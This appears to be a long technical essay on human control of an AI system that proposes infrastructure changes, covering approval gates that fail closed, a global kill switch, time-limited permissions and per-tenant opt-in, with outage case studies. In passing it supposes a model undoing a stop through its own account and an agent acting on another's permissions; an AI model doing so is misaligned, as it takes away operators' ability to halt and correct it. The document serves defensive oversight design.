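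Giving the reviewer a second AI's written comments has had disappointing results in code review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers who received such comments found more of the minor problems but not more of the serious ones. The comments saved them no time and drew their attention to whatever the AI had mentioned. A machine check that can block a change by itself avoids this problem.

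The silent defects in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues served as planted errors, which are deliberate mistakes that test whether a reviewer notices them. Participants fixed 27.8% of the defects in the first three tasks, saw their results, and then fixed 51.4% in the next three. After the feedback, they were no more likely to do extra checks, but they aimed their checks better and more often understood the results of those checks. However, everyone received the feedback, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

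Any boost in alertness may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern holds, planting one bad proposal a month would do little to keep reviewers alert, although it could still help a company measure how many bad proposals they catch.

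## What failing closed means and when it is right

Careful review achieves nothing if the executor can't read the reviewer's decision. Suppose that at 10:40 the reviewer at the company with 400 tenants approves raising tenant 212's limit from 500 to 1,000, and a minute later the database that holds settings and approvals goes down. The executor has a change to apply but can't check whether anyone approved it. The company's engineers need to decide in advance what the executor should do in this situation.

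### Three failure modes

A control fails closed if the software blocks the action the control guards whenever the control breaks or its state is unknown. It fails open if the software allows the action. It fails stale if the software keeps using the last known good version of the missing data.

These terms are ambiguous until someone names the action. "The rate limiter fails closed" could mean that it rejects every tenant's requests, or only that it won't accept new limits. When the database goes down at 10:41, each action needs its own rule:

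| Action | What the software does | Failure mode |
|---|---|---|
| Applying an AI-proposed change | Refuses it | Closed |
| Enforcing tenant 212's rate limit | Keeps using 500, the last value it read | Stale |
| Serving a request that the bot filter cannot check | Serves it unchecked | Open |

The gate can therefore refuse every AI change while the service keeps running for all 400 tenants.

The Coder Cafe, a newsletter by a Google engineer, describes a similar gate at Google, a service that decides whether other systems may do something disruptive, such as rebooting a machine. If the service can't make an informed decision because a dependency is down, it rejects the request. The newsletter adds that such a system must explain its rejections clearly. Otherwise, an engineer could mistake a rejection caused by an outage for a deliberate one.

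### Fail-safe defaults

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists this principle as "fail-safe defaults", one of eight design principles for security, and credits it to E. Glaser in 1965. The principle is to base access on permission rather than exclusion, so nobody has access at first and the system grants it to those who meet stated conditions.

Their reason is that mistakes are easier to notice in one approach than in the other. If an administrator forgets to put someone on a list of permitted users, that person can't get in and complains, but someone left off a list of excluded users gets in, and perhaps nobody notices. Similarly, engineers would soon notice a bug that made the executor refuse approved changes, but one that made it apply unapproved changes could last for months because most proposals are sound.

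*A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) illustrates the principle with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders can't come in through it, but people inside can leave through it in an emergency.

A gate that defaults to "no" and requires approval for every change can still fail open if its error handling applies changes when the approval lookup times out. The Universe of Discourse's *On failing open* (2009) extends the default of "no" to breakdowns, using the example of a login program that can't reach the server that checks passwords. The program doesn't know whether the password is correct, so it should almost certainly deny access.

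Saltzer and Schroeder's glossary includes a precursor to the approval gate called a "prescript". This is a rule that people must follow before they get access, which gives a person a chance to judge whether the access is needed.

### The failurePolicy field in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, has a setting for this choice. Its central server can send each requested change to an outside program, called an admission webhook, which allows or rejects it. As Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control* explains, the failurePolicy field determines what happens when the webhook returns an error or doesn't reply in time. "Fail" rejects the change, and "Ignore" lets it continue. Under either setting, a working webhook can still refuse a change.

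The default policy is Fail, and the server waits ten seconds for a reply, though engineers can set the limit anywhere from one to 30 seconds. In a documentation example that uses both policies, most changes go through if the webhook is down, but changes to access rights are blocked except for users with "breakglass" permission. The server counts rejections caused by a broken webhook separately from those made by the webhook itself, which gives engineers the explanation that The Coder Cafe asks for.

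Some webhooks edit requests instead of accepting or rejecting them, for example by filling in a missing value. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends letting these fail open and using a separate control to check the final result. If the editing webhook is down, changes that already comply still go through, and the later check rejects the rest. This works only if the later check fails closed. In an approval gate, the program that attaches log entries to a proposal could also fail open, but the check for an approval could not.

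Not every add-on keeps the fail-closed default. KEDA is a tool that adjusts how many copies of a program run, and its *Admission Webhooks* documentation lists Ignore as the initial setting in version 2.13. Unless an operator changes that setting, configuration changes go through without the webhook's checks whenever it is down.

Failing closed can also block the repair of the gate itself. The Kubernetes documentation warns about two webhooks that check each other's programs. If both go down, neither can start, because each needs the other's approval.

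Egan, in *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage*, describes an outage at a company whose development teams shared one Kubernetes cluster. During an upgrade, the central server had to update one of its own settings, but a webhook that enforced company policy wasn't responding. The update timed out and the server kept restarting. Machines could no longer report that they were healthy, so an automatic repair system destroyed and rebuilt them in an endless loop, and every team lost service.

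The engineers ended the outage by deleting the webhook. They later limited it to the two kinds of resource its rules covered, in the parts of the cluster the teams could change. Egan doesn't say which failurePolicy the webhook used, but a slow webhook can do damage under either setting because each request waits for the timeout. An approval gate should likewise not cover the changes needed to restart it, or engineers should have an emergency way to bypass it.

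### The argument for refusing

The case for failing closed on AI-proposed changes has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The system works without the AI's change.
2. A wrong change can cost far more than a delayed one.
3. A broken control gives no evidence of permission.
4. So when the state of the control is unknown, the executor should refuse the change.

In *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security*, Massacci questions an assumption close to premise 1. He argues that Saltzer and Schroeder could treat denied access as a safe state because their systems existed to let people use information. Someone who can't read a file is no worse off than before, but denying someone control over a physical system can be dangerous.

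One of his examples is a heating system in Lappeenranta, Finland, that lost its internet connection in an attack. Its controllers kept rebooting to reconnect, which eventually shut off the heating, and people had to disconnect the system by hand to fix it. Another is the Ethiopian Airlines crash of March 2019, in which faulty sensors gave wrong readings to anti-stall software, which forced the plane into a dive even though the pilots tried to override it.

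In both examples, people needed to take control from a machine. A gate that blocks the model's changes does not create that problem as long as engineers can still change settings by hand. If the gate also covers engineers' changes, they need the emergency route.

Premise 1 is still too simple. It holds for changes that would merely improve a healthy system, but tenant 212 is already losing about 200 requests a second while its proposal waits. It can also fail partway through a planned sequence of changes. Suppose a reviewer approves a limit of 1,000 for a weekend sale and a return to 500 on Monday. If the gate breaks on Sunday and the executor refuses Monday's change, the tenant keeps the higher limit. The original approval should therefore cover the return to 500, and the executor should store both steps when it applies the first. Approval for a rollout should likewise cover rolling it back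 if it is half-finished, with the rollback steps stored at the start.

Taken literally, premise 3 is too strong. If reviewers approve 97% of requests, as users of Claude Code do, then an unreadable decision was probably a yes. But an executor that guessed yes whenever it couldn't read a decision would also apply the changes that reviewers had rejected, which the gate exists to stop. Anyone able to overload the approval database could then get unapproved changes applied. If the gate fails closed, the same attack only stops AI changes.

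The 97% may also be too high for proposals made during a breakdown. A network fault that cuts off the approval database could also cut off some of the monitoring data, so the model would have to diagnose faults with less information than usual.

### What a refusal costs

Premise 2 depends on numbers, and the ones in this example are invented. Suppose the executor applies five AI-proposed changes an hour. Without review, 1% of them would do harm, costing $50,000 each on average. Letting them all through would therefore cause an expected 5 × 0.01 × $50,000 = $2,500 of harm an hour. Refusing them all would lose useful changes worth $200 an hour. If the gate were down for eight hours, failing closed would lose $1,600, while failing open would cause an expected $20,000 of harm.

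The break-even point is where 5 × p × $50,000 = $200, where p is the share of unreviewed changes that do harm. This gives p = 0.08%, or one change in 1,250. If p stays at 1%, the break-even cost of a harmful change is $4,000. More generally, the executor should refuse when p × C > v, where C is the cost of a harmful change and v is the value of an average change, here $40.

To show that the model's rate of harmful changes is below break-even, the company would need about 3,750 harmless proposals in a row, or a month of proposals at five an hour around the clock. This follows from a standard statistical rule that if none of n changes does harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3/n. That run would have to include the proposals that reviewers rejected, since a gate that fails open would apply those too.

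With these figures, the company would also be better off without the AI function even when the gate is working. In the experiments on human reviewers, the best group stopped about 76% of the bad requests. At that rate, $600 an hour of expected harm would remain, three times what the suggestions are worth. The next table varies the cost of a harmful change and keeps the other figures the same. It ignores reviewers' pay and any good proposals they reject.

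| Cost of one harmful change | Hourly harm without review | Hourly harm if reviewers stop 76% | Worth running with a working gate? | If the gate breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,500 | $600 | No | Refuse |
| $10,000 | $500 | $120 | Yes | Refuse |
| $2,000 | $100 | $24 | Yes | Apply |

At $10,000, the AI function is worth having only because people review its proposals, so it makes little sense to keep it running without reviewers. At $2,000, the changes are worth applying even without review, which makes them good candidates for a standing approval. Staged rollout and fast rollback can make the lower figures realistic.

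A company should make this comparison separately for each kind of change, because an average over hundreds of rate-limit changes and one database deletion would be a poor guide to either.

### Attacks and outages in progress

Failing closed can be the worse choice when delay is expensive. Suppose someone hijacks a tenant's account at 3 a.m. and floods the shared servers, and the overload also takes down the approval database. The model proposes cutting that tenant's limit from 500 to 50. The outage costs $60,000 an hour, and the on-call engineer will need an hour to end it by hand.

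Suppose the proposal has a 70% chance of being right, which is within the range of success rates for agents on SREGym. Applying it would save an expected $42,000 and, if a wrong change again costs $50,000, cause an expected $15,000 of harm. On these figures, refusing is a mistake that leaves the tenants with an outage the model could probably have ended.

The best reply is to automate such actions separately, under rules that people approve in advance. For example, a standing approval could let ordinary software cut the heaviest user's limit to 100 for 30 minutes whenever the servers pass 95% of capacity. The software would act within seconds, without waiting for the model or the approval database. It would need a stored copy of the standing approval, with an expiry date. Relying on a stored copy is acceptable here because a temporary cut to one tenant's limit can do only limited harm.

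Automatic rollback is one example of this kind of automation. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan to prevent further outages, notes that the company's release system can undo a faulty software release without human intervention.

If the gate failed open in an emergency such as an attack, the executor would apply every waiting proposal along with the one that might end the attack. Urgent changes can also be wrong, even when people make them. Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025, for example, began with a change meant to protect customers from a vulnerability in widely used software.

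Automation approved in advance can't cover emergencies that nobody foresaw. In those cases, a gate that fails closed may prolong an outage until an engineer intervenes. The company can reduce this risk by looking through its past incidents for repairs that would have been safe to automate, and by making sure someone on call can respond quickly.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management system scores each request to a customer's website to help the customer decide which bots to block. The scoring relies on a file of traits that Cloudflare refreshes every few minutes and sends to its whole network.

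Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, explains how that file brought down much of the network. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, so it grew from about 60 traits to more than 200, the most the software could accept. The newer version of Cloudflare's traffic software crashed when it read the file, and visitors saw error pages.

The newer version in effect failed closed for website traffic, although nobody had chosen that. The older version kept running but gave every request a score of zero, so customers who used the scores to block bots turned away many real visitors, while those who didn't use them noticed nothing. The mistake was to turn a missing score into a number that customers' rules could use. To avoid the same mistake, an approval gate needs to record an unreadable decision as unknown, never as a valid answer.

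Engineers ended the main outage at 14:30, about three hours after the first errors, by manually restoring an earlier copy of the file. The software could have kept using that copy from the start. Cloudflare later concluded that with validated default values, it would at worst have lost the real-time fine-tuning of its bot detection.

By spring 2026, Cloudflare had set up its systems to fall back to the last known good configuration where possible. Where it wasn't possible, engineers had decided case by case whether to fail open or closed, depending on whether reduced service was better than none. If Bot Management now received an unreadable file, it would keep using the old one, and if that were missing too, it would fail open so that customers' traffic kept flowing.

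This order suits customer traffic because a ten-minute-old list of bot traits is nearly as good as a new one, and most websites lose more from showing everyone error pages than from letting in some extra bots.

But stale data are safe only while they still describe the system. In July 2025, part of a Google Cloud network lost its connection to the software that controls it and kept forwarding traffic using a stored map, as its designers intended. When the network's layout changed, the map became outdated, and the network lost data until engineers moved services elsewhere and restored the connection (Google Cloud, 2025).

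Some permission checks should also fail open. In June 2025, a policy with blank fields crashed the Google service that checks customers' usage quotas. The service crashed in every region and customers' requests returned errors, according to Google's report, quoted in Willison (2025). Google planned to make these checks fail open, according to a copy of the report posted by its customer Ventrata (2025). If a quota check is down for an hour, some customers may exceed their quotas, but that is usually much less harmful than refusing everyone.

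### Why an old permission is a poor substitute

An AI-proposed change differs from a website request because refusing it usually leaves the service running, while applying it can bring the service down. Relying on the last known approval or switch setting is also risky, because the missing update may have withdrawn that permission. People often turn an AI function off during an incident, when network faults are also most likely to keep the new setting from arriving.

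Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier authority check. They wrote that if someone's authority changes, the system must update every remembered result, which an executor can't do when it can't reach the approval database. At most, the executor could rely on a recent switch setting for a short, fixed time, and it should treat a missing tenant setting as off.

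Cloudflare's own login product, Access, failed closed during the November outage. Most people who tried to log in got an error page and never reached the application behind it, although existing sessions continued. This kept unauthorised people out, but a related failure also kept many customers from logging in to Cloudflare's dashboard when they most needed to change their settings.

At 10:41, then, the executor should keep tenant 212's limit at 500, even though the reviewer approved the change a minute earlier. If the database comes back at 10:50, the executor can find the approval, run its usual checks and set the new limit of 1,000. The tenant will have lost about 200 requests a second for another nine minutes.

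## The global kill switch

When the approval database went down at 10:41, the executor refused AI changes because it couldn't check them. People may also need to stop the AI function even when every control is working. Suppose an update at noon makes the monitoring system report twice the true traffic. The model proposes higher limits for dozens of tenants, and reviewers approve some because the approval screen shows the same wrong figures. An engineer notices the error at 14:00. Reviewers could reject the pending proposals one at a time, but the model would keep drafting more, and the executor is about to apply some already approved proposals.

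The kill switch stops all of this at once by turning off the AI function for all 400 tenants, while their service keeps running.

### What the switch must stop

At 14:00 there may be changes at every stage of the workflow. If the switch only stopped the model from drafting, the executor could still apply every change that reviewers had already approved.

| Stage of the change | What should happen when the switch goes off |
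|---|---|
| The model is drafting it | Halt. The review queue refuses new submissions |
| Pending | Halt. Nobody can approve it, and it expires |
| Approved but unapplied | Halt. The executor refuses it, and the approval expires |
| Half applied | Reverse or finish, as the approved request specifies |
| Fully applied | Leave in place. Engineers decide separately whether to undo it |

Pending and approved changes should expire while the switch is off. Otherwise, turning it back on at 16:00 would release a batch of changes based on the wrong traffic figures.

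Half-applied changes are the hardest case for a kill switch. Suppose the executor has put a new firewall rule on 40 of 100 servers. Halting there would leave two versions running, which can cause faults that neither version causes alone. Reversing the change is usually safest because the old rule was working on all 100 servers before. Finishing is better when there is no safe way back, for example if the executor is converting a database to a new format and other programs have started writing in that format. The request should include the choice between reversing and finishing, so that the reviewer approves it along with the change.

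Reversing a change requires a working executor, so the switch should not shut the executor down or cancel its credential. Instead, the executor should read the switch before each step of a rollout. If the switch is off, the executor runs the rollback steps it stored at the start.

A temporary change, such as the higher limit for a weekend sale, also counts as half applied until it ends. If someone turns the AI function off on Sunday, the executor should still restore the old limit on Monday.

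The kill switch must also suspend any standing approval that lets the executor apply the model's proposals without review. But a standing rule that lets ordinary software cut the heaviest user's limit during an overload should keep working, because it doesn't depend on the model.

### Stopping before rolling back

Turning the AI function off at 14:00 leaves in place the limits that the executor raised after noon, and correcting them takes a rollback. A shutdown is more drastic than either because it stops the service that customers use.

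Engineers should normally use the kill switch first, because they can do so before they understand the fault. A rollback based on a wrong diagnosis can make the fault worse, as it did at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker that lost more than $460 million in 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (US Securities and Exchange Commission, 2013) describes the case.

Knight had written new code for its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The code reused a flag that had activated an old function called Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, where the flag still activated Power Peg. Years earlier, Knight had moved the counter that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, so when trading began on 1 August, the eighth server kept sending orders after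 the customers' orders had been filled. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

Knight had no procedure for halting the router when it behaved abnormally. Staff looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and removed the new code from the seven healthy servers. The flag then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The loss averaged about $10 million per minute of trading. Disconnecting the router would have prevented new trades while staff looked for the cause, though it would not have undone earlier ones. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first under a 2010 rule on brokers' access to markets, according to the SEC (2013).

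### Naming the flag

A kill switch is often a feature flag, a named value that running programs look up in a shared store. Engineers could call it "ai_disabled" or "ai_enabled", and either name works while the store holds a value. But a lot of software treats a missing true-or-false value as false, so the AI would keep running if "ai_disabled" were missing and stop if "ai_enabled" were missing.

| Flag | Value while the AI function runs | If a missing value counts as false |
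|---|---|---|
| ai_disabled | false | The AI function stays on |
| ai_enabled | true | The AI function turns off |

A value can go missing because a new data centre starts with an empty store, a clean-up script deletes an old-looking flag, or a programmer misspells the name.

A well-named flag still needs the right default. OpenFeature's *Flag Evaluation API*, an open specification for the libraries that programs use to read flags, requires the programmer to supply a default value with every lookup. The library must return that default if the network fails or another error occurs, and it should do the same if the stored value has the wrong type. It also returns the default if it was never connected to a flag store. In all these cases, a lookup of "ai_enabled" with a default of false turns the AI function off, while a default of true would leave it on.

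These failures can be hard to notice. OpenFeature advises libraries not to write log messages during lookups, because a single missing flag could flood the logs. If a programmer misspells "ai_disabled" and sets the default to false, the AI function runs normally, and nobody finds out that the switch doesn't work until they need it. If the programmer misspells "ai_enabled" with the same default, the AI function never starts, and someone will probably fix the mistake within hours.

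The executor should also record why it refused a change. With a simple lookup, a false value could mean that an engineer turned the function off or that the lookup failed. OpenFeature's more detailed lookup returns an error code with the default, so the executor can tell the two cases apart and alert someone to a broken flag.

The default for a kill switch should depend on the harm the AI function could do while nobody can stop it, and a long record of normal use doesn't remove that risk. Common advice on flags can therefore lead to the wrong default. LaunchDarkly, which sells a flag service, recommends failing open for stable features and for operational flags that are normally on, such as a caching flag that would make the service much slower if turned off. An AI function that has run every day for a year also fits that description, so an engineer following the advice could set its default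 to true.

Engineers also should not reuse the flag's name for something else. At Knight, the same flag activated new code on seven servers and the old Power Peg code on the eighth. A kill switch needs a name that has never had another meaning, because an old copy of the software may still be running somewhere.

### Permission that runs out

A safe default takes effect only when the library has no value to return, and many libraries keep the last value they received. LaunchDarkly says that during an outage of its flag service, libraries that were already connected keep using their stored values, while newly started ones return the default until they can connect. ConfigCat, another flag service, also keeps using stored values when an update fails. During the same outage, an executor that was already running could therefore still read "enabled" while one that had just restarted treated the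 AI function as off.

An executor that kept relying on an old "enabled" value would miss a stop command. If it still received approvals and applied five changes an hour, it would make 40 changes during an eight-hour outage.

The remedy is to give the permission a time limit. When the executor reads "enabled", it may start new changes for the next 60 seconds. It checks again every 15 seconds, so it has three chances to renew the permission before it expires. If all three checks fail, the executor stops.

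Suppose the executor loses its connection just after reading "enabled", and an engineer turns the function off one second later. The executor can start its last step up to 60 seconds after that reading. At five changes an hour, the chance that it starts any change in those 60 seconds is about 8%. If a step takes at most ten seconds, no AI changes except rollbacks take effect more than 70 seconds after the reading. In general, a disconnected executor stops within L + s seconds of its last reading, where L is the length of the permission and s is the longest time one step can take.

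A permission that expired after five seconds would stop a disconnected executor sooner, but every brief network fault would also interrupt AI changes. The right length depends on how much harm the executor could do before the permission expires. An executor that made hundreds of changes a minute would need a much shorter permission.

The 60 seconds should start when the executor sends its request, because an engineer could turn the function off while the reply is on its way. A stored answer must not renew the permission. Cloudflare's flag service labels such answers "CACHED", which would let an executor reject them.

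This design relies on the executor to obey its own timer. A stricter design gives the executor a credential that expires after 60 seconds and that the login service renews only while the switch is on. The servers would then reject changes from an executor that ignored the timer. The executor would need a second credential that only allowed it to restore stored values, so that it could still reverse a half-applied change.

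### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

A kill switch can cause an outage when engineers use it in an untested way. Cloudflare (2025) reports that one of its kill switches caused 25 minutes of errors for customers who accounted for about 28% of its web traffic.

Cloudflare's engineers were changing its firewall to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. The firewall could inspect the first 128 kilobytes of a request, and they were gradually raising that limit to one megabyte. An internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger limit. The tool had no effect on customers and nobody needed it at the time, so the engineers turned it off with a kill switch for firewall rules.

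They had used this switch several times in earlier incidents and followed the standard procedure. But they had never used it on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The switch correctly skipped the rule. Later code looked for the results of the skipped rules, found nothing and failed, so the server returned an error page to the visitor.

The bug had gone unnoticed for years. It affected only customers who used both the older version of Cloudflare's traffic software and a particular set of firewall rules. The newer version handled the missing results without an error.

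Engineers treated the larger inspection size as a risky change and were rolling it out gradually. The kill switch used a different system that reached every server within seconds. The kill switch change went out at 08:47 and had its full effect by 08:48. Automatic alerts led Cloudflare to declare an incident at 08:50, but engineers didn't reverse the change until 09:11. The reversal restored all traffic in about a minute. Engineers therefore spent most of the 25 minutes finding the cause and deciding what to do.

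Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025), written by a self-described "huge fan" of kill switches, points out that every feature meant to improve reliability adds complexity, which can create new ways to fail. That is a good reason to keep a kill switch simple, but one is still worth having, since Cloudflare had used the same switch to limit earlier incidents.

### Google Cloud's red button

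On 12 June 2025, a policy with blank fields crashed Google's quota-checking service in every region. An off-switch, described as a "red-button" in Google's report, which is reproduced in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), helped end the outage. Engineers had added the switch two weeks earlier, along with the new quota checks, so that they could turn that code off.

Engineers began investigating within two minutes and found the cause within ten. The button was ready after about 25 minutes and had reached every region within 40. So even though the button had been built in advance, preparing and rolling it out took about half an hour after engineers knew the cause. The report doesn't explain why the preparation took so long.

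The button stopped the crashes, but in the larger regions, many copies of the service then restarted at once and overloaded the database they all read from. Google had not made them wait for random intervals before trying again. Engineers had to slow the restarts and move some of the load to other databases. Full recovery in one large region took up to two hours and 40 minutes.

The approval gate could have a similar problem when the AI function comes back on. If the function has been off for two hours, there may be 60 unresolved alerts, and the model could draft a proposal for each within minutes. A reviewer who handles 15 proposals an hour would need four hours to review them. The company should turn the function on for a few tenants at a time and let the queue clear before adding more.

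Google also concluded that it should have turned the new code on gradually, even with an off-switch. It had released the code region by region, but the faulty part didn't run until the policy arrived, and the policy reached every region within seconds. According to the report, a feature flag that enabled the new checks in stages, starting with internal projects, would have exposed the fault before customers were affected. Google promised to put such flags on all changes to critical software and to leave them off by default.

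### Instant reach and testing

An emergency stop has to work quickly everywhere, so a mistake in it can do widespread damage. Cloudflare's switch reached its servers in seconds but broke many of them. Google's worked but took much longer to reach every region.

Staged rollout would have limited the damage at Cloudflare. Cloudflare reports that Snapstone, its system for gradual configuration releases, can now handle control flags like the one from December. But staging also delays a kill switch's full effect. Knight was losing about $10 million a minute, and a rollout in four five-minute stages would have left part of its router trading for at least 15 minutes.

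Gergely argues in *Cloudflare's latest outage proves dangers of global configuration changes (again)* that staged configuration rollout is too much work for many smaller companies because it slows down every release. A company can avoid most of that work and delay by using stages only for shutdowns that aren't urgent. Cloudflare's testing tool wasn't harming anyone, so its engineers could have turned it off on a few servers first and watched for errors. When an AI system is making bad changes, the company should stop it everywhere at once.

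Engineers will rarely use the emergency route, so they should test it thoroughly. The tests should cover every kind of change the executor can make, including changes to limits, firewall rules and database settings, at every stage in the table above. At Cloudflare, past successes with other types of rule did not reveal the problem with "execute" rules. Engineers should test the route again whenever the executor gains a new kind of change.

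A narrow switch also limits the damage from a bug. Cloudflare's switch changed how servers handled customers' requests, so a mistake in it could produce error pages. At the company with 400 tenants, only the model's software, the review queue and the executor need to read the AI switch. If the servers that handle customer traffic never read it, a bug in the switch is much less likely to interrupt service. Engineers should check this by turning off the AI function in a test system and confirming that requests still go through.

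### Who may stop and who may restart

Stopping by mistake usually costs little. Suppose AI changes are worth $200 an hour and a faulty model would do $10,000 of harm in the hour it takes to investigate. Stopping is then worthwhile whenever the chance of a fault is above 2%. Any on-call engineer should therefore be able to turn off the AI function if they suspect a fault, without asking a manager.

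EU law already requires an emergency stop in algorithmic trading, where software decides details such as the price or timing of an order. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires an investment firm to be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on any or all exchanges, an ability termed "kill functionality". Unexecuted orders are like proposals that the executor hasn't yet applied. Cancelling them doesn't undo completed trades, just as stopping the executor doesn't undo applied changes, and the firm needs separate plans for managing those trades.

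The firm must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, which lets it stop one faulty algorithm and leave the rest running. An approval gate could allow the same by labelling each proposal with its tenant, type of change and model version. If only the newest version misinterprets traffic data, engineers could stop that version alone. If they aren't sure which version is at fault, they should stop them all.

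The global kill switch can consist of several switches. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017), an answer from the EU's securities regulator, accepts a combination of switches and procedures if a single decision can immediately withdraw all orders or any subset. So a company with three executors could have a switch for each, but the on-call engineer should be able to use all three with one decision.

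The European Commission's regulation also extends access beyond the traders to compliance staff, who check that the firm follows the rules. They must at all times have direct access to the kill functionality or be able to reach someone who has it. At the hypothetical company, the security team and the support manager on duty might have similar access, since they may hear about harm before the engineers do.

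Outside suppliers shouldn't be able to block the kill switch. ESMA's non-binding *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) advises that firms be able to suspend outsourced trading algorithms without the supplier's consent. If the company rents its AI model from a vendor, the kill switch should be on the company's own executor, so that it still works when the vendor is unreachable.

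Software can also trigger a stop. Knight's main monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, so staff had to notice when the firm had exceeded its limits, which the tool didn't display. The EU regulation requires a limit on repeated executions of a trading strategy. Once the system reaches that limit, it is disabled until a designated member of staff turns it back on. For AI changes, the executor could stop itself after three rollbacks in an hour, or once it has made more changes in a day than it normally does.

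Restarting requires more care than stopping because it can bring the harm back. A named engineer should first identify the cause, confirm that the old proposals have expired, and check the settings that the AI function changed before the stop. A second person should approve the restart. The model's account must not be able to change the switch, or the model could undo the stop.

If the executor stopped only because its permission lapsed while it couldn't reach the flag service, it can resume without a person's approval once it reads a fresh "enabled", because nobody had turned the function off. An automatic stop after three rollbacks should write "off" to the switch itself, so that a restored connection or a restarted program can't clear it.

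### Drills

A drill tests both the software and whether people can use the switch under pressure. The EU regulation requires trading firms to test their business continuity arrangements every year, including the policy for using the kill functionality. Firms must also test how staff with enough authority can reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours. ESMA says it is good practice to consider retesting an algorithm when a firm changes its kill-switch logic.

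Individual teams at Cloudflare ran smaller exercises before the company's emergency-access drill in April 2026. Engineers may need emergency access to reach a kill switch, but the drill didn't test the switch itself. A separate communications team also practised sending updates to customers. Google needed this kind of preparation in June 2025, when an outage took down its status service and delayed its first public report by about an hour.

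At the company with 400 tenants, a useful drill would start with a harmless test change at each stage: one pending, one approved, and one applied to half of a group of test servers. The organisers would disconnect one executor from the flag service and then, without warning, ask the on-call engineer to stop the AI function while the normal login page is unavailable.

They would measure the time from the engineer's decision to the last AI change. With the settings described above, the connected executors should start no new changes after 15 seconds, and the disconnected one should finish its last change within 70 seconds. The setting with the half-applied change should return to its old value. If the engineer spends ten minutes looking for the emergency login, shortening the 60-second permission would make little difference.

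## Opt-in tenant by tenant

The kill switch lets the company stop the AI function for all 400 tenants. The opt-in gives each tenant its own control, because the function stays off for that tenant until an authorised person turns it on.

### Three permissions behind one checkbox

A single "enable AI" box can merge three permissions that a tenant may want to grant separately.

| Permission | What it allows | Who at the tenant should grant it |
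|---|---|---|
| Data | The company may send the tenant's logs and settings to an AI model | The person responsible for data protection |
| Proposals | The model may draft changes to the tenant's settings | The head of the team that runs the tenant's network |
| Application | The executor may apply approved changes | The person who answers for the tenant's outages |

A bank, for example, might let a model read its logs and draft proposals but insist that its own engineers make every change. In a small tenant, one person may grant all three permissions, but should decide on each separately. The software should check that person's role, record each decision and tell the other administrators. *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, by the IT consultancy Everywan, warns that if five people hold the top administrator role, any of them can change such a setting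 without telling anyone.

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent investigates faults in customers' cloud systems and can repair them. According to Microsoft, a new agent can only read until the customer gives it write permission, which can cover as little as one resource. A separate setting determines whether the agent asks before acting, and the agent can act only if both the permission and the setting allow it. When the agent asks, only an administrator can approve, according to Microsoft's *User Roles and Permissions*. That page also lists an "OBO" (on behalf of) fallback for an agent that lacks permissions, so a customer should check whose permissions the agent could use.

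A tenant can also grant the application permission for some kinds of change and withhold it for others. HPE Juniper's *HPE Marvis Actions Overview* explains that Marvis, an AI tool for running networks, either recommends fixes or makes them itself. According to Channel Insider's *HPE Juniper Upgrades Mist AI for Autonomous IT Ops*, customers can choose specific problems for Marvis to fix on its own, such as a stuck switch port.

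### Why an opt-in is not an approval

An opt-in covers changes that nobody has drafted yet, so opting in doesn't establish that any of them is a good idea. When tenant 212's administrator opted in, for example, nobody had proposed a limit of 5,000. Someone still has to judge each exact change before approving it, and for rate limits that is the company's platform team. The opt-in is needed too, because without it the tenant would have no say in whether AI changes its settings.

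A standing approval can replace the approval of individual changes, but not the opt-in, because the tenant may still not want AI making changes of that kind. When a customer chooses a problem for Marvis to fix on its own, that choice is both an opt-in and a standing approval, because it lets the tool change the network without the customer reviewing each fix. OntoCode's *AI changes require preview before apply*, a design record for a small editing tool, separates the opt-in from the approval. An organisation or workspace first opts in to AI features, and a person must still approve a preview of every change.

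### The combined rule

The executor applies a change only if the global switch is on, the tenant has opted in and a valid approval exists. For a change *p* to the settings of tenant *t*:

apply(p) = S ∧ O(t, p) ∧ A(p)

The symbol ∧ means "and", S is the switch, O(t, p) is the tenant's permission to apply this kind of change, and A(p) is the approval. Each input can be in one of five states. The table shows these states for raising tenant 212's limit from 500 to 1,000.

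| State | Global switch | Tenant 212's opt-in | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | The executor read "enabled" in the last 60 seconds | It covers AI changes to rate limits | It is unused and unexpired, and the live limit is still 500 |
| No | An engineer turned it off. Refuse, and let the proposal expire | The tenant declined or withdrew. Refuse, and cancel any approval | A reviewer rejected the change. Refuse |
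| Missing | The flag has no value. Refuse, and alert an engineer | No decision is on record. Refuse | Nobody has decided yet. Leave the proposal in the queue |
| Unreadable | The flag service returns errors. Refuse once the last good reading is 60 seconds old | The database is down. Refuse, and try again before the approval expires | The database is down. Refuse, and try again before the deadline |
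| Out of date | The only answer is an old stored copy. Refuse until a fresh one arrives | It covers an earlier version of the function. Refuse, and ask the tenant again | The live limit is now 200, or the deadline has passed. Refuse |

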